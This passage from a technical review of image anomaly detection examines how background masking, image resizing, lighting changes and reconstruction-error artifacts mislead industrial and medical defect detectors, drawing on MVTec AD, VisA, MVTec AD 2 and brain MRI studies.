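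Across all three optical methods, 230 of 378 alarms touched the defect. That count may overstate how often the detectors respond to the defect, because in eight of the nine combinations of detector and optical method, masks from other images matched about as often.

### What masking the background changes

The simplest remedy is to ignore everything outside the object. AnomalyDINO does this with DINOv2's features. It computes the direction in which the patch features vary most, which often separates object from background, and discards the patches on the background side of a threshold. For each category, Damm and colleagues check the resulting mask on the first normal image and switch masking off if part of the object is missing.

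The mask passed this check in all 12 VisA categories, but in only five of the ten object categories in MVTec AD. It failed on bottles, cables, metal nuts, transistors and zippers, often because the object fills most of the picture. MVTec AD's remaining five categories are textures, which have no background to remove.

None of the three best-known cases from 2020 would therefore have been masked. A mask wouldn't have helped with two of them anyway, because the plank's grain and the bottle's rim are part of the objects.

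Damm and colleagues report that preprocessing raised the image-level AUROC on MVTec AD by about two points with one reference image. The preprocessing includes both masking and adding rotated copies of the reference image. Rotation alone can raise the AUROC for screws from 65.6% to 89.2%, which would add 1.6 points to the average over 15 categories, so masking may have contributed little to the average gain.

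Wang measured the effect of masking separately. In his detector, a small classifier estimates the probability p that a patch belongs to the object. It learns this from masks that the segmentation model SAM 2 drew on normal training images. The detector multiplies each patch's error by

w = f + (1 − f)p

where f is 0.1 or 0.7, depending on the category. A patch that certainly belongs to the background keeps 10% or 70% of its error, so a large enough defect can still raise an alarm if the classifier mistakes it for background.

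To choose f, Wang takes the eight patches with the largest errors in normal training images and calculates the share that lies outside the estimated object. He reports shares of 27% and 42% and uses a cutoff of 40%. If the share is above the cutoff, he sets f to 0.1 for pictures of a single object. A high share can also mean that the mask is incomplete, so some of the patches counted as outside may belong to the object.

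Removing this weighting lowered the image-level AUROC by 0.14 points on cables, 1.05 on one type of circuit board and 3.71 on one of VisA's two macaroni categories. Wang ran each experiment once and warns against reading much into differences below one point. So the effect seems real for macaroni, uncertain for the circuit board and negligible for cables.

A small change in AUROC after masking doesn't prove that the background had little effect on the scores. Masking lowers the scores of good products with dirty backgrounds, which raises the AUROC. It also lowers the AUROC by removing alarms that were correct only because a defective product had a dirty background. The capsule picture counts as a success with or without the mask, so the AUROC would hardly change even though the reason for the detection did.

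Lighting needs a different treatment because a shadow can fall across the object. Wang subtracts a blurred copy of the error map from the original, which removes broad, smooth patterns and keeps narrow peaks. Another filter of this kind, which adapts to each category's normal images, is turned on in eight of VisA's 12 categories but only two of MVTec AD's 15. It could also weaken the signal from a defect that is itself broad and smooth, such as a faint discolouration.

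Cropping is cruder than masking because it removes artifacts at the border together with any defects there. Dinomaly, a leading detector that reconstructs DINOv2-type features, uses only the centre of each image, while Wang's detector uses the whole image. Wang reports an image-level AUROC of 99.4% on VisA, compared with 98.9% for Dinomaly, but the two detectors did not receive quite the same image content.

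Masks can also make an anomaly map look better than the score it accompanies. *RADIOlogy* (Figueira, D'Amicantonio and Bondarau, 2026) presents a detector that needs no normal images. It compares an image's features with phrases such as "flawless bottle" and "bottle with defect". Background patches match neither phrase well and produce noise in the map, so the detector masks them. It takes the typical colour along the image border as the background colour and gives every patch of similar colour the lowest score in the image. This masking fails when the object touches the border, and the detector switches it off for textures.

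However, Figueira and colleagues compute the image score from a single summary of the whole picture, made without the mask. Dirt in the background could still raise that score without appearing on the map. Wang's detector instead applies the weighting to the image score but not to the published anomaly map. In both cases, the map no longer shows how much each part of the image contributed to the score.

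A network can detect defective images well but locate the defects badly. Figueira and colleagues scored MVTec AD with CLIP, an older network trained to match pictures with captions. One version reached an image-level AUROC of 88.2%, but its patch scores had a pixel-level AUROC of 34.7%, so defective pixels usually scored lower than normal ones. Because the image score isn't a sum of the patch scores, this doesn't show that CLIP detected the defects from other parts of the image. But it does make the map of patch scores useless for finding out what the image score depends on.

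## Why can cleaner images make a detector miss defects?

The heatmaps from 2020 marked wood grain, bottle rims and fabric edges, but a heatmap doesn't show what happens when such features change. Kauffmann and colleagues tested this in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025; preprint 2024). They traced part of a detector's score to fine image noise and found that the detector missed more defects when the test images had less noise.

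### A detector that compares pixels

The detector, D2Neighbors, stores images of normal products and compares each new image with them pixel by pixel. Its score is a soft minimum of the squared distances. This equals the KDE score divided by γ, so both detectors rank images identically when they use the same γ. But Kauffmann and colleagues choose γ differently here, setting it so that the average perplexity, the effective number of stored images that share the weight, is 25% of the training set. With 209 good bottles stored, the detector in effect compares a new bottle with about 52 of them.

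The analysis covers only the five MVTec AD categories on which D2Neighbors reached an F1 above 0.9: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. That threshold is lower than it sounds, because 73% of all test images in MVTec AD show defects. A detector that labeled every image defective would have a precision of 73% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.84.

### Splitting the score into frequencies

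Kauffmann and colleagues added a virtual layer in front of the detector to separate coarse shapes from fine noise at the same spot. The layer applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of fixed wave patterns. The coarsest pattern is uniform brightness and the finest alternates from pixel to pixel. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 such patterns per colour channel. The layer then applies the inverse transform, which adds the patterns up and returns exactly the original image. The score therefore stays the same, but LRP can compute the relevance of each frequency on its way back to the pixels.

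Write Δⱼ = x − uⱼ for the difference from stored image j, and vₖ for the k-th wave pattern. The product vₖ·Δⱼ measures how much of the pattern the difference contains. Since the patterns are perpendicular to each other and have length one, the squared distance is

‖Δⱼ‖² = Σₖ (vₖ·Δⱼ)²

Each frequency contributes its own square, just as each pixel does in the ordinary formula. LRP can also assign relevance to pixel i and frequency k jointly:

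Rᵢₖ = Σⱼ Δⱼᵢ vₖᵢ (vₖ·Δⱼ) / ‖Δⱼ‖² · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of stored image j, which comes from the same soft-minimum rule as for the one-class SVM.

A two-pixel image has only two patterns, a coarse one in which both pixels are equal and a fine one in which they are opposite. Suppose the only stored image is (0, 0) and the new image is (3, 1), so the score is 10.

| | Coarse pattern | Fine pattern | Total |
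|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Pixel 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The row totals are the ordinary pixel heatmap, and the column totals are the explanation by frequency. The negative entry means the fine pattern brings pixel 2 closer to the stored image. Smoothing the new image to (2, 2) would remove the fine pattern and lower the score to 8.

On MVTec AD, most of the relevance in the pixel heatmaps fell on the defects, but a noticeable part fell on the background. Breaking the relevance down by frequency helped explain the background part, because defects appeared mainly in the middle frequencies, while the low and high frequencies contained artifacts. At high frequencies, the detector responded to the bottle's border, the text on the capsule, specks on the pill, wood stripes and individual toothbrush bristles.

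These observations come from example images. Kauffmann and colleagues also charted the relevance of each frequency band, averaged over all defective test images. The lowest band contains three frequencies and the highest about 8,000, so a tall bar for the highest band can be the sum of thousands of very small contributions.

### Changing how software shrinks the pictures

The original MVTec AD photographs are much larger than 224 × 224 pixels, so software has to shrink them. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one original pixel for each new one and ignores the rest. This is fast, but it keeps all the noise in the copied pixels and can make fine patterns jagged. Antialiased resizing averages neighbouring pixels instead. If each new pixel is the plain average of 16 original ones with independent noise, the noise variance falls to a sixteenth of its original value.

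Kauffmann and colleagues trained the detectors on images shrunk with the nearest-neighbour method in the software library OpenCV. To simulate a change that an engineer could make after deployment without altering the camera, they shrank the test images with antialiasing in Pillow, another common library.

The preprint reports that the false negative rate of D2Neighbors, the share of defective products it misses, rose from 4% to 26%. The table gives the F1 before and after the change, including for two variants of D2Neighbors. The ℓ1 version adds up absolute differences instead of squares, and the ℓ4 version adds up fourth powers.

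| Category | D2Neighbors | ℓ1 version | ℓ4 version | PatchCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.91 |
| Capsule | 0.91 → 0.73 | 0.91 → 0.45 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
| Pill | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.88 |
| Toothbrush | 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.87 | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.89 → 0.64 |
| Wood | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.93 → 0.71 | 0.93 → 0.78 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
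| Average | 0.92 → 0.80 | 0.93 → 0.74 | 0.91 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.85 |

The exponent matters because noise is usually weak but widespread, whereas a defect is strong and local. Suppose noise changes 10,000 numbers in an image by 0.1 each and a defect changes 500 numbers by 1 each. With absolute differences, noise contributes 1,000 of the 1,500 total, or 67%. The noise share falls to 17% with squares and to 0.2% with fourth powers. The capsule results fit this explanation well. The capsules lie on a rough surface that produces noise all over the picture, and the ℓ1 version's F1 halved while the ℓ4 version's hardly changed.

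On bottles and toothbrushes, however, the ℓ4 version lost the most. A likely reason is that bristles and bottle rims have strong contrasts, which a fourth power amplifies and antialiasing weakens. If so, higher exponents would protect against faint noise but not fine, high-contrast detail.

PatchCore compares learned features instead of pixels, so its decline is more surprising. Toothbrushes account for about three quarters of its average loss, and its F1 fell by only 0.01 to 0.04 in the other four categories. Kauffmann and colleagues don't give its false negative rate, but false alarms alone can hardly explain its F1 of 0.64 on toothbrushes. If PatchCore still caught every defective toothbrush, its F1 would be at least as high as that of a detector that flags every image, which is 0.84 at the benchmark's overall share of defects.

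The preprint suggests that the bent bristles on defective toothbrushes are so thin that they no longer show up in PatchCore's features after antialiasing weakens them. But a PatchCore model that blurs its input during both training and testing reached 0.98 on the same antialiased toothbrushes, so the images must still contain enough information to detect the defect. The mismatch between noisy stored patches and cleaner new ones seems to matter more than the loss of detail.

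Kauffmann and colleagues had already used antialiasing in 2018 to protect their one-class SVM from aliasing. This created no such mismatch, because they trained the SVM on patches of the same picture whose anomaly scores they then explained.

### Why the scores fall together

Suppose all good products look alike apart from random noise, which has variance σ² in the stored images and τ² in the new ones. For images of D numbers, the average squared distance between a new image and a stored one is

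D(σ² + τ²) + contribution of the defect, if any

Cleaner test images have a smaller τ², which lowers every product's score by the same amount, while the threshold stays the same. A defective product can then score below the threshold and pass inspection. This happened with the drilled plank after a different camera softened its grain in the image.

*How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, describes the extreme case where less noise makes a detector classify every instance as normal. The measured effect was smaller, since D2Neighbors still caught 74% of the defective products.

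In the plank example, the AUROC is 100% before and after the change, and lowering the threshold from 95 to 85 would fully fix the detector. After a change of resizing software, an engineer could likewise set a new threshold by rescoring some good products. The preprint doesn't report AUROC for this experiment or results with a new threshold, so it's unclear how much of the loss comes from keeping the old threshold. Some of it may come from antialiasing softening the defects themselves.

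Misses are harder for the engineer to notice than false alarms, which put many good products among the rejects. Misses lower the reject rate, which looks like an improvement in production. The engineer could catch the problem by also monitoring the scores of accepted products, because those scores would all have dropped.

Cleaner images can also raise the scores. The effect on a pixel distance depends on whether the artifact varies from image to image or is always the same. Suppose a camera adds the same faint stripes to every picture. The stripes cancel out in x − uⱼ and don't affect the score. With a better camera that adds no stripes, each new picture would differ from all the stored ones by those stripes, so every score would rise and good products would set off alarms.

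JPEG compression can raise or lower the scores. It applies a discrete cosine transform to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds the results, usually most coarsely at high frequencies. The rounding removes fine noise, which lowers a pixel distance, but strong compression also leaves visible edges between the blocks, which can raise it.

### Darker pictures and false alarms

In practice, worse images are probably a more common problem than cleaner ones. *ISP-AD*, which introduces the screen-printing images Deng later used to measure false alarms, cites benchmark studies that found most public datasets biased towards ideal imaging conditions. A detector that performs well on such data may face darker, noisier or less carefully framed images in a factory.

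In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) tested this on MVTec LOCO, a dataset of products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They assigned each test image at random to one of seven conditions: unchanged, three levels of darkening, and three levels of zooming out. None of these conditions changes which parts a product has.

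Detectors that score images at least partly by their distance from normal data lost 9.7 to 34.1 AUROC points. Among the strongest, CSAD fell from 97.7% to 68.1% and SALAD from 96.4% to 62.3%. Under both kinds of change, many normal images scored higher than the median unchanged anomalous image. A threshold low enough to catch half of those anomalies would therefore reject many good products. In the resizing experiment, by contrast, scores fell and the detector missed defects.

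The AUROC fell so far partly because the test mixed the conditions. Suppose two good products score 1 and two defective ones score 3, and darkening a picture adds 5 points. If all four pictures are dark, the order stays the same and the AUROC remains 100%. If only one picture of each kind is dark, the good products score 1 and 6 and the defective ones 3 and 8. One of the four good-defective pairs is now in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 75%.

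Efe and Temizel also trained a classifier on normal images and on artificial anomalies that an image-editing model made by altering normal images. The classifier scores a new image without comparing it to stored normal data. Its AUROC fell only from 93.2% to 92.5%, although its training included neither darkening nor zooming out. This supports the idea that measuring distance from normal data causes much of the sensitivity, but the classifier also differs from the other detectors in its network and training data. Efe and Temizel make no claim about real changes in lighting or camera position, because robustness to artificial changes may not carry over to them.

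### Real lighting changes on MVTec AD 2

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents the successor to MVTec AD, with eight new inspection tasks and more than 8,000 images. These include transparent and overlapping objects and very small defects. The training images are all defect-free, and the test images can have real lighting changes that the training images lack. MVTec, the company that publishes the dataset, keeps the defect masks for part of the test set private, so researchers have to submit their results to its server.

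The main measure is AU-PRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve. It measures how much of each defect region the anomaly map covers, on average, at thresholds that few normal pixels exceed. The detectors that Heckler-Kram and colleagues tested scored below 60% on average. Lighting is only one reason, since the defects in the dataset are also harder to find.

Comparing two private test sets isolates the effect of lighting better. According to *SuperAD* (2025), each scene appears under at least four lighting conditions, including underexposure, overexposure and additional light sources. MSFlow, one of the tested detectors, had a 51.1% lower AU-PRO on the mixed-lighting test set than on the standard one.

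*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) broke down another detector's results by condition and found much smaller effects. The detector, INP-Former, reconstructs an image's features from a few prototypes of normal appearance, and the paper compares versions with one and six prototypes. The table shows the change from regular lighting in percentage points. AU-PRO covers only thresholds that at most 5% of normal pixels exceed. The same shift name can refer to different lighting changes in different categories.

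| Condition | AUROC, one prototype | AUROC, six prototypes | AU-PRO, one prototype | AU-PRO, six prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | +0.73 | +1.11 | −0.28 | +0.49 |
| Shift 1 | −5.07 | −1.72 | −4.28 | −9.26 |
| Shift 2 | −0.24 | −0.15 | +0.46 | −3.40 |
| Shift 3 | −6.72 | −2.53 | −1.43 | −5.90 |

The version with six prototypes kept more of its image-level AUROC under all three shifts but lost more of its ability to locate defects. These results come from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

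Each AUROC in the paper covers images taken under a single lighting condition. If an extra lamp raised the scores of all products equally, the AUROC wouldn't change, but a threshold chosen under regular lighting would reject more good products. The small losses in AUROC show that INP-Former can still rank products under most of these lighting conditions, but not that a factory could keep its threshold when the lighting changes. Calculating the AUROC across mixed conditions, as in the test of MSFlow, reveals such shifts in scores.

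### Noise, blur and compression in newer detectors

Researchers have tested noise and blur mostly by altering existing images. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023) trained detectors on ordinary MVTec AD images and tested them on versions with altered brightness or contrast, defocus blur or Gaussian noise. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) also tests detectors under artificial drift. According to Efe and Temizel's summary, it reports that even detectors that are almost perfect on MVTec AD perform worse on real production data.

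Some newer detectors tolerate such changes well. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (2026) presents a CLIP-based detector that detects objects in unsuitable surroundings. Its performance remained stable under JPEG compression and Gaussian noise and dropped slightly under heavy blur. This is weak evidence about industrial defects, because compression may hide a hairline scratch but still leaves a misplaced object recognizable.

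*HLGFA* adds noise to the training images to reduce false alarms from hairs and stains. This prepares a detector for dirtier images but doesn't test what happens when images become cleaner. In a detector like D2Neighbors, extra noise in the stored images would raise the scores of both good and defective products. An engineer would then set a higher threshold, and defective products in cleaner test images could still score below it.

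## Why does reconstruction error follow edges, texture and brightness?

D2Neighbors and KDE compare a new image with stored images of other objects. No two planks have the same grain, so the grain remains in the difference. A reconstruction method instead compares the image with a version rebuilt from the image itself. In principle, that version could match every stripe of a plank and differ only at the drilled hole. Medical researchers similarly treat the difference between a scan and its reconstructed healthy version as a map of disease.

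Reconstruction-based detection assumes that a model trained on normal images can restore the normal parts of a new image but not the anomaly. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) still gives this as the reason autoencoders work, but warns that the error on a single image may not reveal an anomaly if the training data contain anomalies too.

The assumption can break in two ways. If the model copies the anomaly into the reconstruction, the residual there is close to zero and the detector misses it. If the model blurs fine normal detail, the residual is large at edges and in textured areas where nothing is wrong.

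Suppose intensities run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), healthy tissue has intensity 0.5 and a lesion has intensity 0.6. A model that replaces the lesion with healthy tissue leaves a residual of 0.1. The brain borders a black background, so a reconstruction that misplaces this boundary by one pixel leaves a residual of 0.5. The boundary pixel scores five times as high as the lesion pixel, or 25 times with squared errors, so any threshold low enough to mark the lesion also marks the boundary.

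The same can happen to the score of the whole image. A round lesion with a radius of 20 pixels covers about 1,260 pixels, and its squared residuals add up to 12.6. If the reconstruction of a round brain with a radius of 80 pixels is one pixel too small all the way round, about 500 pixels are wrong by 0.5, and their squared residuals add up to 125.

Very small lesions hardly affect an average over the whole scan. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) calculates the effect for software that builds images from a scanner's raw measurements. A small fresh stroke fills less than a ten-thousandth of the brain. If the error is uniform across the rest of the brain, erasing the stroke completely would change the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a common measure of overall accuracy, by about 0.03 decibels.

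### Discs drawn into healthy brains

In *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022) measured how much such errors matter. They used 800 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of healthy young adults, 60% for training and 40% for testing. In the central slice of each test scan, they altered a disc with a radius of 20 pixels at a random place in the brain. They used average precision, the area under the pixel-level precision-recall curve, to measure how well the residual located the disc.

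The first experiment used no trained model. Meissen and colleagues blurred the original healthy slice to simulate a reconstruction that removes the disc perfectly but loses a little sharpness. They gave the discs uniform intensities between 0 and 1. For discs between 0.2 and 0.6, average precision fell steeply even with little blur. The average brain pixel has an intensity of 0.446, so these discs were about as bright as ordinary tissue. Discs brighter than 0.6 were easier to find, partly because few normal pixels are that bright, so the residual is likely to be large.

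In the second experiment, Meissen and colleagues changed the texture inside the disc but left its overall brightness almost the same. Shuffling all the disc's pixels destroys its structure, yet the shuffled disc was about as hard to find as a uniform disc of intensity 0.44. Discs with pixels shifted towards or away from the centre were even harder to find. They conclude that the texture of an anomaly is irrelevant to this kind of score. The texture of normal tissue does matter, because blurring it leaves a residual.

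When real trained models reconstructed the healthy slice, average precision dropped at intensities around 0.4, as in the simulation. The ordinary autoencoders performed like a Gaussian blur with σ = 5 pixels. A VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that builds its code from a learned dictionary, performed like a blur with σ = 0.61.

The sharper models were therefore better detectors, but only when the disc was left out of their input. When they reconstructed the slice with the disc in it, the ranking of the ordinary autoencoders reversed, so those with larger codes did worse. The VQ-VAE's performance dropped the most because it copied the disc. Across the models, lower reconstruction error tended to go with worse localization.

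Uniform discs are a crude substitute for disease, and Meissen and colleagues note that they didn't test anomalies such as abnormally sized structures. They also suggest the problem is less severe in colour images, given the success of these methods in factories. Colour doesn't remove the problem, though, since the autoencoder that scored a contaminated bottle mostly by its rim worked on colour images.

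A more realistic test gave a similar result. *Evaluation of pseudo-healthy image reconstruction for anomaly detection with deep generative models* (2024) uses PET scans, which show how much sugar brain tissue consumes. The researchers lowered the signal in healthy scans in a pattern typical of Alzheimer's disease. The reconstruction error rose significantly only when they lowered the signal by 20% or more, because the model's ordinary error hid smaller changes.

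### Copying and blurring in trained autoencoders

In *What do we learn?*, Bercea, Rueckert and Schnabel (2022) found both failures on chest X-rays. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on 8,154 healthy images and tested whether the residual separated other healthy images from those of patients with COVID-19 or lung opacity. The second column of the table gives the structural similarity between healthy images and their reconstructions. This measure compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and a value of 1 means the images are identical.

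| Model | Similarity on healthy images | AUROC, COVID-19 | AUROC, lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial autoencoder | 0.949 | 55.9% | 56.2% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.752 | 44.8% | 39.7% |
| β-VAE | 0.613 | 77.4% | 69.6% |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.652 | 68.5% | 64.9% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.965 | 95.1% | 82.6% |
| MorphAEus | 0.839 | 86.8% | 83.9% |

The spatial autoencoder keeps its code in a grid laid out like the image. It rebuilt healthy lungs almost perfectly but reproduced the disease too, so it detected little. The variational autoencoder blurred details such as the ribs, and its AUROC was below 50%, meaning that diseased images usually had a smaller error than healthy ones. The β-VAE, which restricts the code more strongly, had the worst reconstructions but detected disease better than the other two.

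The adversarial autoencoder trains against a discriminator, as a GAN does. The lungs it reconstructed looked healthy but didn't match the shape of the patient's, which left large residuals on normal tissue. MorphAEus, Bercea and colleagues' own model, addresses this by first predicting a healthy image and then warping it smoothly to fit the patient. Without the warping, its AUROC fell from 86.8% to 73.4% for COVID-19 and from 83.9% to 66.0% for lung opacity. This is good evidence that misplaced normal structures account for much of the residual, as in the example of the shifted boundary.

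Among healthy images, MorphAEus produced its highest residuals on those with implanted devices, text, doctors' annotations or unusual backgrounds. Bercea and colleagues report that the residual on text or a device was often much higher than on a small lesion. The denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove artificial noise, copied the devices into its reconstruction, and Bercea and colleagues believe this is mostly why it scored better. They suggest removing such images from the test set or adding a classifier that recognizes text and devices. Removing the images would raise the AUROC but wouldn't change how the detector responds to pacemakers when a hospital uses it.

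A detector can also succeed even when the assumption fails. In another experiment, Bercea and colleagues trained the models on chest X-rays and tested them on other kinds of image, such as head scans, hands and handwritten digits. The spatial autoencoder reproduced these images so well that a classifier rarely mistook its reconstructions for chest X-rays. Its residual still separated the other images from real chest X-rays with an AUROC of 92% to 100%. Bercea and colleagues suspect that differences in intensity range or background explain this, which would mean the detector was right for a reason unrelated to failed reconstruction.

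*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with a small code can still copy inputs unlike its training data. Suppose all the training data lie on a diagonal line, at points such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). One number is enough to encode each point, and the simplest network that reconstructs them all also reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly. By analogy, a network that learns to reproduce normal differences in brightness might also reproduce an image that is far too bright.

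They found such blind spots in an image model too. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched the possible codes for images that the network reconstructs well. One image resembled none of the digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal digit was 8.47.

Bouman and Heskes made these images by decoding points they had picked, so the result shows that blind spots exist but doesn't show that real defects fall into them. Only some networks had blind spots, depending on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and the blind spots could vanish in one round of training and return in the next.

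Later results on model size are mixed. In *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024), small autoencoders detected anomalies best and medium-sized ones worst, although the training data included anomalies. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) starts from a baseline based on Bouman and Heskes with an AUROC of 86.6%. A larger autoencoder reached 89.3%, and a combination of masking, sparsity and a new training objective reached 92.9%. Copying therefore doesn't depend only on size. A higher average doesn't show that the blind spots are gone, because a network can have blind spots that no test image falls into.

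### The same failure in likelihood models

The squared residual is closely related to a probability. If ε = x − r(x) is the residual of an image with d numbers, *ARES* (2022) points out that

−log P(ε) = (d/2) log 2π + ‖ε‖²/2

when every component of ε follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Ranking images by squared residual is thus the same as ranking them by a likelihood that expects equally large errors everywhere. A model that learns the density of normal images itself might be expected to do better, since the true density would give a perfect score.

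Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that several types of generative model can give higher likelihoods to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained on. In the best-known case, a model trained on the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in its training data.

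Serrà and colleagues offered an explanation in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019). Simple images tend to receive high likelihoods whatever they show. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes one of their experiments, which starts from random noise and averages neighbouring pixels step by step to make the image simpler. Their correction uses the size of the compressed image file as a measure of complexity:

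corrected score = bits the model needs − bits a general compressor needs

Suppose a plain image has a negative log-likelihood of 2 bits per dimension under the model and compresses to 1 bit per dimension, while a normal photograph has a negative log-likelihood of 3 and compresses to 4. The plain image looks more normal by likelihood alone. Subtracting the compressed size gives the plain image a score of 1 and the photograph a score of −1, so the plain image now counts as more anomalous.

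Reconstruction error has the same bias, since smooth images are easy to reconstruct. Bercea and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on chest X-rays. Its reconstruction error distinguished chest CT scans from the X-rays with an AUROC of only 14.0%, which means the CT scans usually had the smaller error. They note that the CT images were generally smoother.

Ren and colleagues blame the background. A likelihood combines contributions from all pixels, so a large background can outweigh the object. They divide the likelihood by that of a second model meant to capture only background statistics. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (2021) lists this work and Serrà's as successive attempts to explain the failure that Nalisnick and colleagues found.

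Researchers have since proposed a more general explanation. Bercea and colleagues cite work from 2020 that found that low-level features common to all natural images dominate likelihoods. Bouman and Heskes cite a similar account from 2021 for variational autoencoders, in which the low-level features of normal and unfamiliar images are highly correlated. Complexity and background then look like two cases of the same problem. Corrections based on file size or background are also limited, because a small lesion doesn't change either one much in a scan.

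### Changing how the residual is measured

One remedy replaces the pixel difference with structural similarity. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the similarity of two windows is

SSIM = [2μν / (μ² + ν²)] · [2c / (σ² + τ²)]

where μ and ν are the average intensities in the image and the reconstruction, σ² and τ² are the variances, and c is the covariance. In the lesion example, μ = 0.6 and ν = 0.5. If the fine pattern is otherwise the same, the similarity is 0.98, so the lesion hardly registers. If the reconstruction instead blurs healthy texture into a flat grey, the covariance is zero and the similarity drops almost to zero. Structural similarity is thus useful for anomalies that disturb a pattern, but it makes errors from blurring worse.

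The effect also depends on the product. In the FCDD comparison on MVTec AD, the autoencoder that used structural similarity (AE-SS) did much better on carpet than the one that used pixel differences, but no better on screws.

Another remedy accounts for some parts of the brain varying more than others. Solal, Hassanaly and Burgos (2023), in *Leveraging healthy population variability in deep learning unsupervised anomaly detection*, divide the residual at each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) by the standard deviation of healthy scans at that position. Suppose healthy scans have a standard deviation of 0.25 at the brain's boundary and 0.02 deep inside. The misplaced boundary now scores 0.5/0.25 = 2 and the lesion scores 0.1/0.02 = 5, so the lesion ranks higher. The same lesion at the boundary would score only 0.1/0.25 = 0.4.

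Solal and colleagues tested this on PET scans with a simulated 30% loss of metabolism. The average correlation between the map and the true mask rose modestly, from 0.441 to 0.487, but they don't report a paired test of the gain. The standard deviation also measures how much people differ rather than where the model errs. If the model always misdraws a structure that looks alike in everyone, dividing by its small standard deviation makes the error larger. Solal and colleagues acknowledge that it remains hard to tell the model's errors from anomalies.

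*ARES* adjusts the score by image rather than by position. It argues that the normal size of the error depends on the image's code, so the score should allow more error for an image that is hard to rebuild.

A simpler approach uses healthy people to set one threshold for the whole brain. *Patch vs. Global Image-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in MR Brain Scans* (2021), which studies early Parkinson's disease, gives the example of a threshold set above 98% of the errors in healthy controls. The other 2% of healthy voxels exceed it, and many of them probably lie at edges. The method therefore looks for regions where the number of voxels above the threshold distinguishes patients from controls.

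Researchers often deal with edge errors by deleting the edge. *Guided Reconstruction with Conditioned Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) smooths the residual with a median filter and shrinks the brain mask in three steps, mainly to remove residuals from poor reconstruction at sharp edges. It then discards marked areas of fewer than seven voxels. These steps leave edges inside the brain, and they also remove real lesions that are small or close to the surface. If each shrinking step removes one layer of voxels, a spherical brain with a radius of 35 voxels loses about 24% of its volume.

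Comparing learned features instead of pixels doesn't remove the problem either. *Learning Global and Local Features of Normal Brain Anatomy* (2020) reports that feature-based scores followed brain metastases more clearly than pixel differences did, with an AUROC above 0.7, but the feature-based scores also marked some deformed structures outside the brain tissue. The detector in *One-Class SVM on siamese neural network latent space for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) doesn't use the residual, yet it produced many false positives in the brain's fluid-filled cavities (ventricles) and in the fluid near its surface. The researchers suspected that the scans were imperfectly aligned and excluded the fluid from the map.

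### Changing how the image is rebuilt

The other group of remedies aims to reconstruct healthy tissue accurately without simply copying the input. A denoising autoencoder trains on healthy images with added noise and learns to return the clean version. At test time it receives the scan without added noise and removes whatever resembles the training noise. Fine-grained noise would teach it only to smooth, so for lesions the noise should be coarse, with blobs about as large as the lesions.

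This keeps healthy detail sharp, but it works only for anomalies that look like the noise. In one of Bercea and colleagues' examples, the denoising autoencoder missed disease that affected almost an entire lung. In *IterMask3D*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2025) consider the method impractical for finding all kinds of disease because it requires knowing in advance what the anomalies look like.

Diffusion models also add noise to the test image, which hides part of the anomaly before the model rebuilds it. In *Patched Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023) add noise to only one patch at a time, leaving its surroundings intact as a guide, and join the rebuilt patches after covering the whole slice. The table compares four models by the Dice overlap of their maps with tumours and multiple sclerosis lesions, and by their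 average error on healthy scans.

| Model | Dice, tumours | Dice, multiple sclerosis | Error on healthy scans (× 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 32.9% | 7.1% | 30.6 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 37.1% | 3.6% | 10.1 |
| Diffusion | 40.7% | 6.4% | 13.5 |
| Patched diffusion | 49.0% | 10.4% | 11.1 |

Patched diffusion reconstructed healthy brains more accurately than ordinary diffusion and also located lesions better. This differs from what Meissen and colleagues found for autoencoders, presumably because the noise keeps the diffusion model from copying the patch. But the denoising autoencoder had the lowest error on healthy scans and the worst result on multiple sclerosis, so that error alone is a poor guide to how well a model detects lesions.

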